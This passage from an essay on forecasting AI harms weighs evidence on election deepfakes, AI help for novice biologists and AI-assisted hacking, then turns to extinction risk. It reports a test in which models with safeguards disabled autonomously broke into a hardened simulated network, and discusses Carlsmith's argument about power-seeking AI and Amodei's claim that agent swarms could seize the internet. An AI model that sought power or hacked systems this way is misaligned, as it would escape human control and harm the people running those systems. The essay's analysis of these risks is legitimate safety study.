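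In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases from that year's elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This is good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the elections. It can't rule out small effects, because the publicly known cases leave out recordings that circulated privately, and nobody can say how many votes a particular fake changed. Technology companies had promised to fight deceptive election content, but the tools for making it remained easy to get, so those promises probably explain little of the result.

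The warning about biology was more serious. In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this claim in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

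That comes to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a useful amount of help. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded 69 percent of the time and the others 55 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For a typical task, the estimated effect of AI ranged from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The trial tested models from mid-2025, near the start of Amodei's window, and its participants were beginners. Trained biologists might gain more from the help, or might need it less. The result is evidence against a large boost for novices from those models. The trial measured capability, so it doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack.

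The warning about cyberattacks has held up best. In *The Near-Term Impact of AI on the Cyber Threat* (2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of attacks over two years. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. That rise came after the two years had ended, so it supports the forecast's direction better than its timing. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

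Evidence about capability is more striking. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which was hardened and had no deliberate weak point. The two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. But the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Attacking a real company would be harder, so we can't infer from the test how much damage to expect.

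### What each standard would have said

The way people spread these alarms would have been a poor guide to whether the alarms were justified. In 1976, television coverage of swine flu showed pictures of people wearing masks in the 1918 pandemic. Survivalists stored food ahead of the year 2000, and headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Security companies that warned about AI hacking also sold security products. A critic who dismissed every warning with such features would have been right about several of them but wrong about cyberattacks.

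Past frequencies would have been a better guide for some warnings than for others. The flu advisers knew that previous new strains had led to pandemics, but they had only a few cases to go on, and earlier doctors might never have noticed a strain that died out in one barracks. For the millennium bug, people could have looked at leap years, which had caused date errors for decades without disaster. Doctored photographs and misleading captions would have been a sensible reference class for deepfakes. Criminals had taken up many earlier tools that made hacking easier, so past experience supported the cyber warning.

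Expert estimates were most useful when they included probabilities. The flu advisers' private range of probabilities would have supported making a vaccine, and Anderson's 5 percent, which he described as fairly typical among engineers, supported making contingency plans rather than fleeing to the hills. The World Economic Forum's ranking is harder to judge, since experts can rank a danger first without thinking it likely. "Almost certainly" is much clearer, because in British intelligence assessments it means a probability of about 95 percent or more.

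Under the structural-argument standard, people would have examined the steps between capability and harm. A fake video has to reach voters and change their minds, and many of them settled on a party long ago. A novice with perfect instructions still has to keep cells alive. A hacking program acts directly on the computers it attacks, so fewer steps remain. Someone who compared these warnings in 2023 might reasonably have worried more about hacking than about elections. But it's easier to identify the decisive step once we know the results, so a fair test of this standard would need people to write down their reasoning beforehand.

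### From smaller warnings to extinction

A record of failed warnings should lower our trust in the people who gave them. Suppose harm follows half of a careful person's warnings and a tenth of an alarmist's. An alarmist would then be nearly six times as likely as a careful person to have three unrelated warnings pass without harm. We should give less weight to the word of someone with that record when they warn of extinction, but not to their arguments.

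It is also hard to generalize from successful smaller warnings to warnings about extinction. Most of the smaller warnings were about people misusing AI, while Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that seek power themselves and that people fail to stop. The simulated break-ins support his early premises, because hacking is one of the skills he thinks would help an AI gain power. They don't show that a model would choose to hack for that purpose, since the institute had told these models to attack.

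The finding that ordinary precautions would stop nearly all recent attacks is some evidence that people can contain the danger. But those attackers often used cheap open models. The stronger models in the institute's test got through a hardened network, though without the human defenders that a real company might have. Neither result shows how well people would contain a more capable system that was actively resisting them. Experience with smaller harms also comes from cases where people could make repairs and try again, as the hospitals did after the faulty screening, but nobody could do that after extinction.

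Amodei worries that by sometime between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Because his claim is about what the swarm might be able to do, it could still be true if no takeover happens by then. GPT-2, similarly, could write fake news, but few people used it to do so. To test the claim, Amodei and his critics would need to agree beforehand on what AI agents would have to achieve in a controlled trial, and what result would show he was wrong.
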